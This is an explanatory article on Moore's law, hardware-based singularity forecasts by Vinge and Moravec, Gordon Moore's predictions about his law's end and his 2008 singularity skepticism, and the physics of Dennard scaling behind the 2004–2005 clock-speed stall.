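# Gordon Moore's doubts and the 2004–2005 clock-speed stall as evidence against accelerating returns

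## What Moore's law, clock speed and price-performance each measure

The technological singularity is a predicted period of extremely rapid change brought about by machines more intelligent than people. Forecasts of its date have relied on the falling price of computing and on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, the chemist and Intel co-founder who made that observation, expected the law to end and thought a singularity unlikely. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in 2004–2005 after decades of exponential growth. Both facts seem to count against the forecasts, but how much depends on which quantity a forecaster extrapolated, because component counts, clock speeds and prices have followed different trends.

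### Dating machine intelligence by the price of hardware

The prediction rests on a feedback loop in which machines that exceed human intelligence could design still better machines, and so on, until progress became too fast for people to follow. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady progress of computer hardware, for which he cited *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec.

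Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. If single neurons computed far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware performance would then start to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work needed to sustain the trend. Clock speeds did level off on that schedule, but because of heat rather than design difficulty.

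Many later forecasts followed Moravec's method. He estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, plotted how much computing a fixed sum had bought over the years, and extended the line until a cheap machine matched the brain. His 1988 book put the brain at ten trillion operations per second. It predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer in 2030. *The Universal Robot*, which Moravec presented at the same symposium as Vinge, equated that speed with the combined speed of ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers.

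In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, published ten years after the book, Moravec (1998) redid the calculation. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, handles roughly ten images a second, each of about a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected a machine of that power to cost about $1,000 some time in the 2020s.

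Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that the new target was ten times the old one because he had switched from scaling up by number of neurons to scaling up by volume. The date hardly moved, since computing had meanwhile been getting cheaper at a faster rate. He checked his figure against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because the agreement depends entirely on that fraction, which nobody had measured.

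Vinge and Moravec both expected sufficient hardware to arrive before machine intelligence. Vinge thought the software would need much trial and error, and so would arrive only after hardware substantially more powerful than the brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that machines running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after he expected such machines to be cheap.

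### Five quantities

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. Components are the circuit elements printed onto silicon, such as transistors (tiny switches) and resistors, though later versions of the law usually count only transistors. More components give a designer more to work with, but their number alone does not determine how fast the chip runs.

When Moore first drew his chart, he was interested in the cost per component. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) describes a trade-off. Putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads its cost over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the whole circuit. The cost per component therefore falls to a minimum and then rises as the circuit gets more complex. In 1965 the minimum was at about 50 components. Moore expected it to be at about 1,000 by 1970, with each component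 costing a tenth as much to make. In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore (2003) estimated that the average price of a transistor had fallen over 35 years from about a dollar to two ten-millionths of a dollar.

Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, measured in hertz. Each cycle is one pulse of a regular electrical signal, the clock, which synchronizes the parts of the processor. A three-gigahertz processor runs three billion cycles a second.

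Single-thread performance is how fast a processor runs one sequence of instructions that cannot be split up. Clock speed is only one ingredient of it. The time a program takes is

time = number of instructions ÷ (instructions per cycle × clock speed).

A 2-gigahertz processor that completes two instructions per cycle executes four billion instructions a second, more than a 3-gigahertz processor that completes one per cycle. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) therefore warns against treating clock speed as performance, as advertising and the popular press often do. Peak instruction rates are also misleading, because an Intel Pentium could complete up to four instructions per cycle, but sophisticated processors of this kind averaged slightly more than one on many programs.

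Price-performance is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Moravec extrapolated this kind of quantity. His 1998 chart gives the MIPS per $1,000 of computer for 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The early ones are mechanical calculators, which have no chips and no clock speed in the modern sense. If a manufacturer halves the price of an unchanged processor, price-performance doubles. It also doubles when two processors sell for the old price of one, although a task that can't be split between them runs no faster.

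The computer architect John Hennessy (2019) broke down forty years of growth in total processor throughput, which rose about 1.4-fold a year, or roughly a millionfold overall. Clock speed rose from 3 megahertz to 4 gigahertz, a factor of about 1,300, which accounts for around half of the doublings. Handling wider numbers contributed a factor of 4, and completing more instructions per cycle contributed a factor of 10 to 20. The last factor, 32, came from putting 32 processors on one chip, which does not improve single-thread performance.

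### Moore's two versions and the eighteen months

Moore was director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor when he wrote the 1965 article. He observed that the number of components per chip at which cost per component was lowest had been doubling roughly every year, and he saw no reason for the pace to change for at least ten more years. At that rate, a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He based the forecast on little data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts four real data points on the chart, for 1962 to 1965, plus one for a single transistor in 1959. The forecast still came true, which surprised Moore.

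In 1975 Moore predicted that the yearly doubling of components per chip would slow. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) attributes the sixteen doublings since 1959, a growth of about 65,000 times, to three causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely, which together account for a factor of about 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", or designing circuits to waste less silicon. A new type of memory chip then in development had almost no waste left to remove, so this source of growth was about to run out.

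Moore (2006), in *Moore's Law at 40*, recalled rounding the share of cleverness to half of the total. Removing half of the sixteen doublings leaves eight in sixteen years, or one every two years, which is the 1975 version of the law. Moore expected new memory chips to sustain yearly doubling a little longer, with the slower pace arriving by the end of the decade. The chips failed commercially because stray radiation wiped out their data, and the pace slowed at once.

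Many people know Moore's law as a doubling every eighteen months, usually of computer performance. Moore disowned that figure in his 2003 address to chip engineers: "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years." He credited it to his Intel colleague David House. According to the account reproduced in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, House had combined two trends: components were doubling every two years and transistors were also getting faster, so performance should double sooner than the number of components. His estimate was fairly close to the trend on Moore's own chart, where the performance of Intel's processors had doubled about every twenty months since 1971.

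Although Moore disavowed the eighteen-month figure, he said in an undated interview, Semiconductor Digest's *Moore's Law extended*, that transistor counts had doubled every eighteen months "for a while". Still, the popular version substitutes one quantity for another. House's figure depends on transistors continuing to get faster, while Moore's 1975 version depends only on their number growing, so a halt in clock speeds counts against House's figure but not Moore's. The management scholar Ethan Mollick (2006) concludes that Moore's law has been a series of different laws, and that the revisions made it look like one accurate prediction.

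### Doubling times and logarithmic charts

If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) over t years, so small differences in T become large differences in growth over time. The table compares Moore's two intervals with House's and with a slower pace of two and a half years. Fortune (2015) reported that Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, gave that last interval for advances in chip manufacturing in July 2015.

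| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | about 1,050,000 times | 20 years |
| 1.5 years | 13.3 | about 10,300 times | 30 years |
| 2 years | 10 | 1,024 times | 40 years |
| 2.5 years | 8 | 256 times | 50 years |

After two decades, yearly doubling is ahead of doubling every two and a half years by a factor of 4,096.

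The same arithmetic explains why Moravec could raise his estimate of the brain tenfold without upsetting his dates. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which costs a little over three years at one doubling a year and about eight years at one every two and a half. But if computing has to become a million times cheaper before the target comes within reach, the same change in doubling time moves the date by thirty years. Forecasts of this kind can survive a fairly large mistake about the brain. They are much more exposed to a mistake about the trend. (Only an error on the scale of Vinge's ten orders of magnitude, or 33 doublings, would matter as much.)

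Forecasters usually draw such trends on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis stands for multiplication by the same number. On Moore's 1965 chart every step is a doubling, so 8 components sit at height 3 and 8,192 components at height 13. Exponential growth becomes a straight line on such a chart, because taking the logarithm of N = N₀ × 2^(t/T) gives

log₂ N = log₂ N₀ + t/T,

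and the line climbs 1/T steps a year. A shorter doubling time means a steeper line. If the doubling time itself keeps shrinking, the line bends upward. A double exponential, which is growth whose rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, has this upward curve.

Moravec's price-performance chart bends upward. Calculation became about a thousand times faster between 1900 and 1940, doubling every four years. The computing available at a given cost rose a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, doubling every two years. Moravec put the doubling time at eighteen months in the 1980s and about twelve in the late 1990s, and saw hints in the graph that it would shorten further. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made this kind of bend central to his law of accelerating returns. But an upward bend does not prove a double exponential, because several straight stretches, each steeper than the one before,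 look much the same on a chart that covers a century. Such stretches give no reason to expect the next one to be steeper still.

For decades all these measures improved together, and people came to call the whole trend Moore's law. But one measure can stop improving while another continues. Around 2004 clock speeds and single-processor performance stalled, while the National Research Council found that the number of transistors per chip kept growing exponentially. Fortune (2024) reported that the transistor count no longer doubled every two years, even though computing kept advancing quickly. Price-performance, on which Moravec's dates depend, can keep rising through both slowdowns as long as a dollar buys more total computing each year.

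## What Gordon Moore said about the end of his law and about the singularity

Writers on the singularity often confuse Gordon Moore's opinion that his law would have to end with his opinion that a singularity was unlikely. He repeated the first for about twenty years and supported it with arguments about atoms, heat and money. He gave the second in a few sentences in 2008, in reply to a magazine survey, for a reason unrelated to chips.

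### Dates for the end of the law

In his February 2003 keynote to chip engineers, Moore said that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever, because the curve always predicts some catastrophe if extended far enough. When he last plotted his industry's revenue against the world's GDP, the two lines met in 2017. The industry would then have been the entire economy, which was impossible, so its growth had to slow. He told the engineers that "no exponential is forever" and that their job was to delay the end.

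This argument proves that growth must stop, but not when. Moore used the size of atoms to estimate dates. Chipmakers fit more transistors on a chip mainly by shrinking them. Each new generation of manufacturing process cuts the width of the smallest features to about 0.7 of what it was, which halves a transistor's area. No feature can be smaller than an atom, so only a limited number of generations remain.

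| Date | Occasion | Moore's estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1997 | Intel Developer Forum | About five more generations; a colleague's figure of 2017 | 2012 (at three years a generation) to 2017 |
| February 2003 | Chip engineers' conference | Another decade "probably straightforward" | 2013 or later |
| April 2005 | Fortieth anniversary of his article | 10 to 20 years to a fundamental limit | 2015 to 2025 |
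| September 2007 | Intel Developer Forum | 10 to 15 years | 2017 to 2022 |
| April 2015 | Fiftieth anniversary of his article | Law dying "in the next decade or so" | About 2025 |

In *Gordon E. Moore*, Gibbs's September 1997 interview for Scientific American, Moore said only that "we may run out of gas" eventually, because materials consist of atoms. He was more specific at Intel's developer forum that month, where he showed an electron micrograph of a transistor from the quarter-micron generation (a micron is a thousandth of a millimeter). Its gate insulator, the film that separates the transistor's control electrode from the silicon below, was only several molecules thick. He expected about five more generations before the industry reached fundamental limits. A colleague who had extrapolated all the curves together got a date of 2017, which Moore called "well beyond my shift".

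Five shrinks from a quarter of a micron lead to about 0.04 microns, and Intel reached its 0.045-micron generation in 2007. The gate insulator reached its limit at about that point. Moore told the September 2007 forum that it was down to five molecular layers and could not usefully get any thinner (Smalley, 2007, *Gordon Moore joins IDF's 10th year celebration*). Intel switched to a hafnium-based insulator, which gives the same electrical effect with a thicker film. Moore was therefore right in 1997 about the limit and the number of generations left before it, but the limit applied to only one material, and shrinking continued after Intel replaced it.

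His 2003 forecast also held up well. He thought conventional transistors could keep shrinking for ten years, give or take two, down to widths of about 30 nanometers. Below that, he said, the industry might need a new shape, such as the "tri-gate" transistor, whose gate wraps around three sides of the silicon. Intel's transcript gives this width as 30 nanometers, while the conference's own record, *Moore Transcript*, gives 20. Intel started selling chips with tri-gate transistors in 2012, on a process it called 22-nanometer.

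In both his 1997 and 2003 talks, Moore predicted roughly a decade or more of further shrinking, followed by serious trouble. But the press gave the talks opposite headlines, *Moore says Moore's Law to hit wall* (Kanellos, 1997) for the first and *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* for the second.

The April 2005 estimate is harder to interpret. Moore said that transistors would approach the size of atoms in two or three generations, which would have taken between four and nine years, but he also said that a fundamental limit was 10 to 20 years away. He probably gave the longer figure to allow for engineers' ingenuity, since he remarked that no one had ever been able to see more than two or three generations ahead. He made a similar estimate in 2007. He said that the limits had always looked two or three generations away and engineers had kept pushing them back, but that they would hit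 something fairly fundamental in "another decade, decade and a half." Fortt (2007), in *Live*, reported that Moore said at the same event that seemingly impossible barriers melt as the industry gets closer to them.

By 2015 Moore had a reputation for predicting the end of his law. When an interviewer raised this in *The Law That's Not a Law* (Courtland, 2015), he replied that he had "never quite predicted the end of it" and had only said that he could not see past the next couple of generations. He then estimated that it would last about another decade.

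Moore's later estimates of when his law would end are more consistent than they seem. The latest dates in his estimates from 2005, 2007 and 2015 were 2025, 2022 and about 2025. His dates still look a bit like an end that is always ten years away, which is not much of a forecast. The two-year pace was already slipping by mid-2015 and had ended by 2024. Moore died in March 2023, at 94 (Noble and Hafner, 2023, *Gordon E. Moore, Intel Co-Founder Behind Moore's Law, Dies at 94*), before the last of his dates.

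### A gradual end, and what would follow it

When asked in 2003 what would happen if his law hit a wall, Moore said that a wall was the wrong way to look at it and that progress would "degrade rather gracefully". He had already halved the pace of his law once, in 1975, and he joked that nobody cared. He expected that even after transistors stopped shrinking, designers would have billions of them on a chip to arrange in new ways.

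In 2015 he also told Courtland that manufacturers would "continue to squeeze cost out of the products for quite a while" after they could no longer make anything smaller. This matters more to anyone extrapolating price-performance than the date when shrinking ends, because falling prices alone can keep that trend going.

In 1997 Gibbs asked Moore whether running many processors at once could be a stopgap when the law ended, and Moore called it "an ultimate solution". A research consortium at Caltech that worked with Intel had found that a parallel machine could speed up most kinds of problem. But Moore pointed out that adding chips raises the cost of a computer in proportion to their number, whereas a new generation of chip usually delivers more performance for about the old price. Parallel computing therefore improves price-performance only if the processors themselves keep getting cheaper.

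### The chart and the warning

Moore was much less successful with processor performance. His 2003 chart of Intel's processors showed "no sign of decelerating", and growth had, if anything, sped up in the most recent period. Within about two years, clock speeds had stalled. Lecture slides from Simon Fraser University, *08 Technology*, put the growth of processor performance at about 12 percent a year from 2011 and more recently at 3 to 4 percent. Performance takes six years to double at 12 percent a year and twenty years at 3.5 percent.

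Yet Moore went straight from that chart to the cause of the trouble, which was heat. "I don't want a kilowatt in my laptop", he said. Processors were giving off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb. Leakage, the current that flows through transistors even when they are off, was also rising steeply and exponentially.

He had worked through the arithmetic at the 1997 forum. A chip's power is proportional to its clock speed, to its capacitance (how much charge its circuits must move for each volt) and to the square of its voltage. Over two generations, Moore supposed, the clock might run 5 times as fast, each unit of area might have 4 times the capacitance, and the chip might double in size. At the same voltage, power would rise by a factor of

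5 × 4 × 2 = 40,

so a 10-watt processor would become a 400-watt one. To hold it at 10 watts, engineers would have to divide the voltage by the square root of 40, or about 6.3, taking it from 3.3 volts to roughly half a volt. Operating there, he said, "isn't much fun either".

In 2003 Moore guessed that voltages would stop falling at around one volt, and immediately apologized for the guess because he had been wrong about so many other limits. He was roughly right this time, and the voltage limit had a lot to do with the stall in clock speeds. But he did not conclude that performance growth was about to slow, because he expected better circuit design and new kinds of transistor to contain the heat, much as earlier inventions had overcome earlier obstacles.

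### Limits that he got wrong

Moore had good reason to distrust his own sense of what was impossible. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and they have difficulty printing anything smaller than the light's wavelength. In a 2003 talk, Moore recalled once thinking that the industry would never get much below one micron, a couple of wavelengths of visible light. When manufacturers moved to ultraviolet light, he thought a quarter of a micron might be the limit. By the time of the talk, they were producing chips in volume at 90 nanometers, about a third of that.

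The gate insulator surprised him even more. Around the time he co-founded Intel in 1968, he had calculated that it could not get much thinner than 100 nanometers. He had pictured atoms landing at random on the silicon, which would leave holes in a thin layer. But the oxide forms by a chemical reaction that builds it up evenly, and by 2003 it was about two nanometers thick. He also thought that wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, would never grow beyond 200 millimeters across, but the industry went to 300. He explained to Gibbs that the crystal they are sliced from hangs from a thin seed as it grows, and he had assumed that the seed could not carry much more weight.

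All of these mistakes put the limit too early. Each time, Moore worked out where a method he knew would fail, and then somebody changed the method. That is a reason to suspect that his later dates are too early as well. This reason is weaker where the limit is the atom itself, since engineers can replace an insulator but have nothing smaller than atoms to build with. In 2007 and 2015, Moore cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had named the speed of light and the atomic nature of matter when asked about the limits of microelectronics. Moore told Courtland that he did not see how anyone would ever get around those two.

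Moore was equally wary of extending curves and declaring limits. His 2006 essay mentions extrapolations he made partly to show how ridiculous the exercise could be, including one that implied 57-inch wafers by 2000. The essay also describes how one trend sped up. For decades a new generation had arrived about every three years, but the interval fell to two once companies recognized the pattern and tried to get ahead of one another.

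In the 2003 discussion, Moore gave another reason to expect progress to continue. He called chip design "a bootstrap operation", because more powerful computers let people design more complicated chips, and he thought this would keep things going "for some time". Ray Kurzweil bases his law of accelerating returns on very similar feedback. Moore evidently saw no conflict between this feedback and the rule that every exponential ends.

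### The hundred-billion-dollar head start

Moore doubted that another technology would take over if silicon stopped improving. He said in 2003 that silicon chips were the result of well over $100 billion of accumulated research and development, and that a replacement would have to reach the same level of capability "sort of in one step". Otherwise it would be worse or more expensive than what customers could already buy, and would never earn enough money to fund its own improvement.

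The sum was, if anything, too low. In 1997 Moore had told Gibbs that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year, and that this was about a tenth of the industry's total, which he put at $20 to $30 billion a year. At that rate the industry would have spent another $100 billion within four or five years.

Moore was skeptical of the alternatives to silicon chips that people asked him about. He said the ones he had seen tended to suit particular problems that were hard to calculate any other way. He thought quantum computing was a very long way from being practical, and he would be surprised if it ever got there. In 2005 he said that in nanotechnology, making one tiny machine is different from connecting billions of them. In 2015 he called graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, "very interesting", but thought that several billion transistors on a silicon chip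 would be hard to beat.

Moore knew that a new technology could replace an established one, because he had helped semiconductor memory replace magnetic cores. In Intel's early days, computers stored data in these tiny magnetic rings, and people in the core business used to invite him to their conferences so they could laugh at the latest challenger. Semiconductor memory eventually beat cores on both cost and performance. That took a huge investment, even though magnetic memory, unlike silicon today, did not have decades of heavy spending behind it.

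Moore's argument is strongest against a rival technology that has to beat silicon at everything. It is weaker against one that starts with a single job silicon does badly, as Moore's own remark about special problems suggests, and then uses the revenue to improve. The argument also assumes that silicon keeps improving. If silicon stops, a rival has unlimited time to catch up, provided that somebody funds its development. Moore's case therefore doesn't rule out a slow handover, but it makes a quick one unlikely, which is a problem for anyone who needs a new technology to continue the trend just as the old one stops improving.

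### The 2008 survey

In June 2008 IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a largely skeptical special report on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, repeats the joke that the singularity is "the rapture of the geeks". For one feature, the magazine asked ten well-known scientists and technologists, including Moore, what they thought. Only three of the ten expected a singularity within seventy years, according to the blog post *The Singularity* (2008).

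Moore's reply in *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008) begins, "I am a skeptic." He did not believe a singularity was likely, "at least for a long time", and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." He nevertheless reasoned that human evolution had produced much more than intellectual ability. People can manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies, and he could not see how machines would reach that level of complexity, even if they became intellectually more capable than humans.

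Moore did not mention transistors, heat, atoms or his law in his response. Another respondent, Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm, made the kind of argument that readers might expect from Moore. He wrote that exponential growth requires exponential consumption of resources, that this always has limits, and that intelligent machines would be no exception. The psychologist Steven Pinker said that more hardware would not be enough even if it came, because sheer processing power "is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

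People have understandably merged Moore's expectation that his law will end with his doubts about the singularity. Markoff (2016), in The New York Times, described the singularity as "predicated on Moore's Law". If it is, it seems natural to conclude that Moore doubts the singularity because he expects his law to end. An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* lists Moore among those who dispute the idea and, in the same sentence, describes his law as often cited in support of it. A writer at The Daily Grail complains that technology has not advanced as fast as the singularity "predicted via Moore's Law", and adds in parentheses that Moore, whom the writer mistakenly calls Kevin, is himself a skeptic.

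Both halves of this are accurate, but the causal link between them is missing. Nine months before the survey appeared, Moore had given his law another ten to fifteen years. At one doubling every two years, that would allow chips with between 32 and about 180 times as many transistors. Vernor Vinge, who wrote the closing article of the same special report, thought that Moore's law could "continue for some time" and stood by his own date of 2030 for the singularity. The two men had similar views on hardware. Whether the increase would be enough depends on how much computing intelligence needs, which Moore did not estimate.

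Moore was not especially pessimistic about machine intelligence either. In 1997 he bet that people would be able to hold an intelligent conversation with a computer "certainly within 50 years and probably within 20", and it took about 25. He thought the obstacle was more software than hardware, but that powerful hardware would give programmers more ways to attack it.

### Hands and bodies

The reason Moore gave has little bearing on the feedback loop behind the idea of a singularity. He granted, at least for the sake of discussion, that machines could have the intelligence, and a machine does not need fingers to design a chip. His objection matters only if physical work, such as building factories and running experiments, slows the process. This is a serious possibility, but Intel was already automating some of its physical work. When Moore described the company's plants in 1997, automated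 vehicles and monorails moved the silicon wafers, and workers no longer picked them up with tweezers.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote for the same special report, took dexterity just as seriously but was more hopeful. He listed the manual skill of a six-year-old among four abilities that a machine with truly general intelligence would need, and thought that achieving all four might take 10 years or 100. Even so, he saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have agile legs and dexterous hands by the middle of the century. Moore named no specific obstacle to this. Brooks built robots for a living, so his judgment on this point carries more weight than Moore's.

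### How much his opinion should count

Within weeks, Intel's chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, took the opposite view. In a keynote at the company's developer forum in August 2008, he spoke favorably of the singularity and suggested that machines might overtake people in their ability to reason in the not too distant future. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists him as a speaker at that year's summit, alongside Kurzweil and Vinge. Rattner was running Intel's research at the time, while Moore had long since retired from managing the company and had told the 2003 conference that he was "sort of obsolete on this stuff".

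Moore's views on the end of his law still deserve careful attention. He had spent his career making chips, and he gave reasons that other people could check against the size of an atom. The conclusion that the law must end therefore doesn't depend on his authority, though his predicted dates do. His record suggests treating those dates as rough and probably a little early.

Moore was not an expert on the singularity as he was on chips, and he did not claim to be. His skepticism was a thoughtful engineer's hunch, as was Rattner's optimism. Both men knew how chips were likely to develop over the following decade, but they disagreed about the singularity.

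## Why clock speeds stopped rising in 2004 and 2005

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot. For three decades, smaller transistors had switched faster and used less power, so chipmakers could raise the clock speed in each generation without a matching rise in heat. Around 2004, the power savings ran out. The engineers who first worked out why smaller transistors were better had noticed this weakness thirty years earlier.

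### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and five colleagues at IBM calculated what happens to a transistor when all its dimensions shrink together. (The National Research Council reprinted their paper in its 2011 report.) In these transistors, the gate controls the current through a channel in the silicon. The transistor switches on when the voltage on the gate passes a level called the threshold voltage.

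Their method divides every length by the same factor k, including the length and width of the channel and the thickness of the gate insulator. It also divides every voltage by k, and multiplies by k the concentration of the impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the fields inside the transistor stay the same and electrons move at the same speed as before. The rest follows in five steps:

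1. Current falls by k. Each unit of the channel's width carries as much current as before, but the channel is k times narrower.
2. Capacitance, the charge that the circuit must move for each volt, is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness. Area falls by k² and thickness by k, so capacitance falls by k.
3. Delay is the time the current takes to move that charge, or capacitance × voltage ÷ current. That comes to (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, so the transistor switches k times as fast.
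4. Power is voltage × current, so each transistor uses k² times less.
5. Each transistor takes up k² times less area, so k² times as many fit on the chip. Power per unit of area is k² × 1/k² = 1, the same as before.

Dennard and his colleagues concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, the cooling problem would be "essentially unchanged". They tested the method by building transistors at k = 5, with an insulator 20 nanometers thick instead of 100 and a channel about one micron long instead of five. When they divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its measured curves matched the smaller one's. They attributed the exact match partly to luck, since better measurements showed electrons moving about 10 percent less easily in the smaller device.

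The standard formula for the power that a chip uses in switching gives the same result. It is the one behind Moore's 1997 sum about the 400-watt processor:

P = aCV²f

Here C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock speed and a the fraction of the circuits that switch in a given cycle. A typical new generation of chips had a k of about 1.4. For one transistor, C falls to 0.71 of its old value and V² to 0.51, while f rises by 1.4. The product is 0.71 × 0.51 × 1.4 = 0.51, so each transistor needs half the power. A chip of the same size can therefore hold twice as many transistors, run them 40 percent faster and give off the same heat.

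### Clocks that rose faster than the rule allowed

Real chips got hotter anyway. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, puts the power of Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, at half a watt. By 2003 Moore was comparing a processor's heat to a light bulb's.

One reason is that chipmakers did not lower the voltage as Dennard's method required. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, found that the supply voltage stayed at 5 volts for four generations, from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. The industry could do this because it had just switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth as much power as the previous type. From the half-micron generation onward, the voltage fell roughly in step with the size of the features, at about 10 volts per micron, which gives 5 volts at half a micron and 1.3 volts at 0.13 microns.

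Power density also rose because clock speeds doubled with each generation, although transistors were getting only about 1.4 times faster. Designers got the rest mainly by deepening the pipeline, dividing the work on each instruction into more and shorter steps so that each clock cycle could be shorter. But even if the voltage falls exactly as Dennard prescribed, doubling the clock speed each generation multiplies power per unit of area by about 1.4. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had risen thirtyfold since the mid-1980s.

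Part of the rise in clock speeds in the 1990s came from deeper pipelines, which could not have kept raising speeds forever even if voltages had kept falling. Each pipeline step has to do some useful work, which limits how short it can be. Longer pipelines also waste more work when the processor guesses wrong. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a result the processor does not have yet, so it guesses and starts work early. If the guess is wrong, that work and the energy it used are wasted. With fifteen branches in progress at once, the processor must guess each one correctly 99.3 percent of the time to get all fifteen right nine times out of ten.

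### Leakage and the one-volt floor

Voltages stopped falling because transistors leak current even when switched off. Electrons in warm silicon have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross a channel that should be closed. Lowering the threshold voltage lowers the barrier, and the number of electrons that cross it rises exponentially.

In 2006 Dennard returned to the subject with two IBM colleagues. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, equated a tenfold change in leakage with a change of about 100 millivolts in the threshold of a hot chip. Roughly, then,

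leakage ∝ 10^(−threshold ÷ 0.1 volts).

Leakage hardly mattered when threshold voltages were high. The larger transistor in the 1974 experiment had a threshold of about 2 volts, and shrinking the transistor fivefold lowered that to 0.4 volts. But halving the threshold again, to 0.2 volts, makes the leakage a hundred times larger.

Horowitz and colleagues calculated that a simple 90-nanometer circuit with a 1-volt supply works best with a threshold voltage of 0.18 volts. Shrinking the circuit by another factor of 1.4 would lower the threshold to 0.13 volts and multiply each transistor's leakage by about 3.3. Since the same area would hold twice as many transistors, its leakage current would rise by a factor of about 6.5. Designers could lower only the supply voltage, but then the transistors would slow down, because their speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

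Dennard's group saw in 1974 that leakage would not shrink with everything else. The only remedy they considered was to divide the absolute temperature by k too. With a k of 1.4, that would take a chip from room temperature to about −59°C in one generation and −120°C in two. They rejected the idea because the cold would also make electrons move more easily, which would upset the rest of the calculation. They worried about leakage mainly in memory chips, which store data as small charges that can leak away.

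Chipmakers reached the limit with the 90-nanometer generation, at supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, close to what Moore had guessed. Dennard, Cai and Kumar concluded that if chipmakers lowered both the supply and threshold voltages again in the next generation, the chips would use more power for the same performance than if they left the voltages unchanged. Horowitz and colleagues estimated that leakage power in a well-designed chip would by then be about 30 percent of its switching power. They argued that designers accepted this leakage deliberately, because a higher threshold voltage would have required a higher supply voltage and used even more power.

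The power formula shows how a constant voltage affects heat. The table gives the effect of one generation with k = 1.4, ignoring leakage.

| Supply voltage | Clock speed | Power per unit of area |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1.4 | Rises 1.4 times | Unchanged |
| Falls by 1.4 | Doubles | Rises 1.4 times |
| Constant | Unchanged | Rises 1.4 times |
| Constant | Rises 1.4 times | Rises 2 times |
| Constant | Doubles | Rises 2.8 times |

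At a constant voltage, a chip full of smaller transistors gets hotter even if the clock does not speed up. If the clock speeds up as much as the transistors allow, the heat per unit of area doubles every generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected a fourfold rise over two generations.

Better cooling would not have helped for long. A cooling system four times as effective would have allowed two more generations, or a doubling of the clock speed, and the next two would have needed another fourfold improvement. Manufacturers now sell chips that need liquid cooling. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the opening chapter of Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis's standard textbook *Computer Architecture* (2025), mentions recent Intel and Nvidia chips rated at nearly 1,000 watts. But these chips use the extra power to do more things at once, and their clocks are no faster.

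### Intel's cancellations

In May 2004 Intel cancelled Tejas, the next version of its Pentium 4 desktop processor, and Jayhawk, a server chip with the same basic design. It had planned to release both in 2005. Intel spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that chips with two processors were coming sooner than planned, so it made no sense for customers to standardize on Tejas and Jayhawk first. He did not mention heat in the remarks eWeek reported.

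Intel still intended to sell a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in 2004. On July 29, *Intel Delays Highest-Speed Pentiums* (Morgenstern, 2004) reported that the chip would be at least a quarter late. On October 14, Intel cancelled it and said that 3.8 gigahertz would remain its top speed for the foreseeable future. The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* still predicted that the company would probably pass 4 gigahertz in 2006, but the textbook's list of milestone processors has an Intel chip at 3.3 gigahertz in 2010 and none with a standard clock of 4 gigahertz until the middle of the 2010s.

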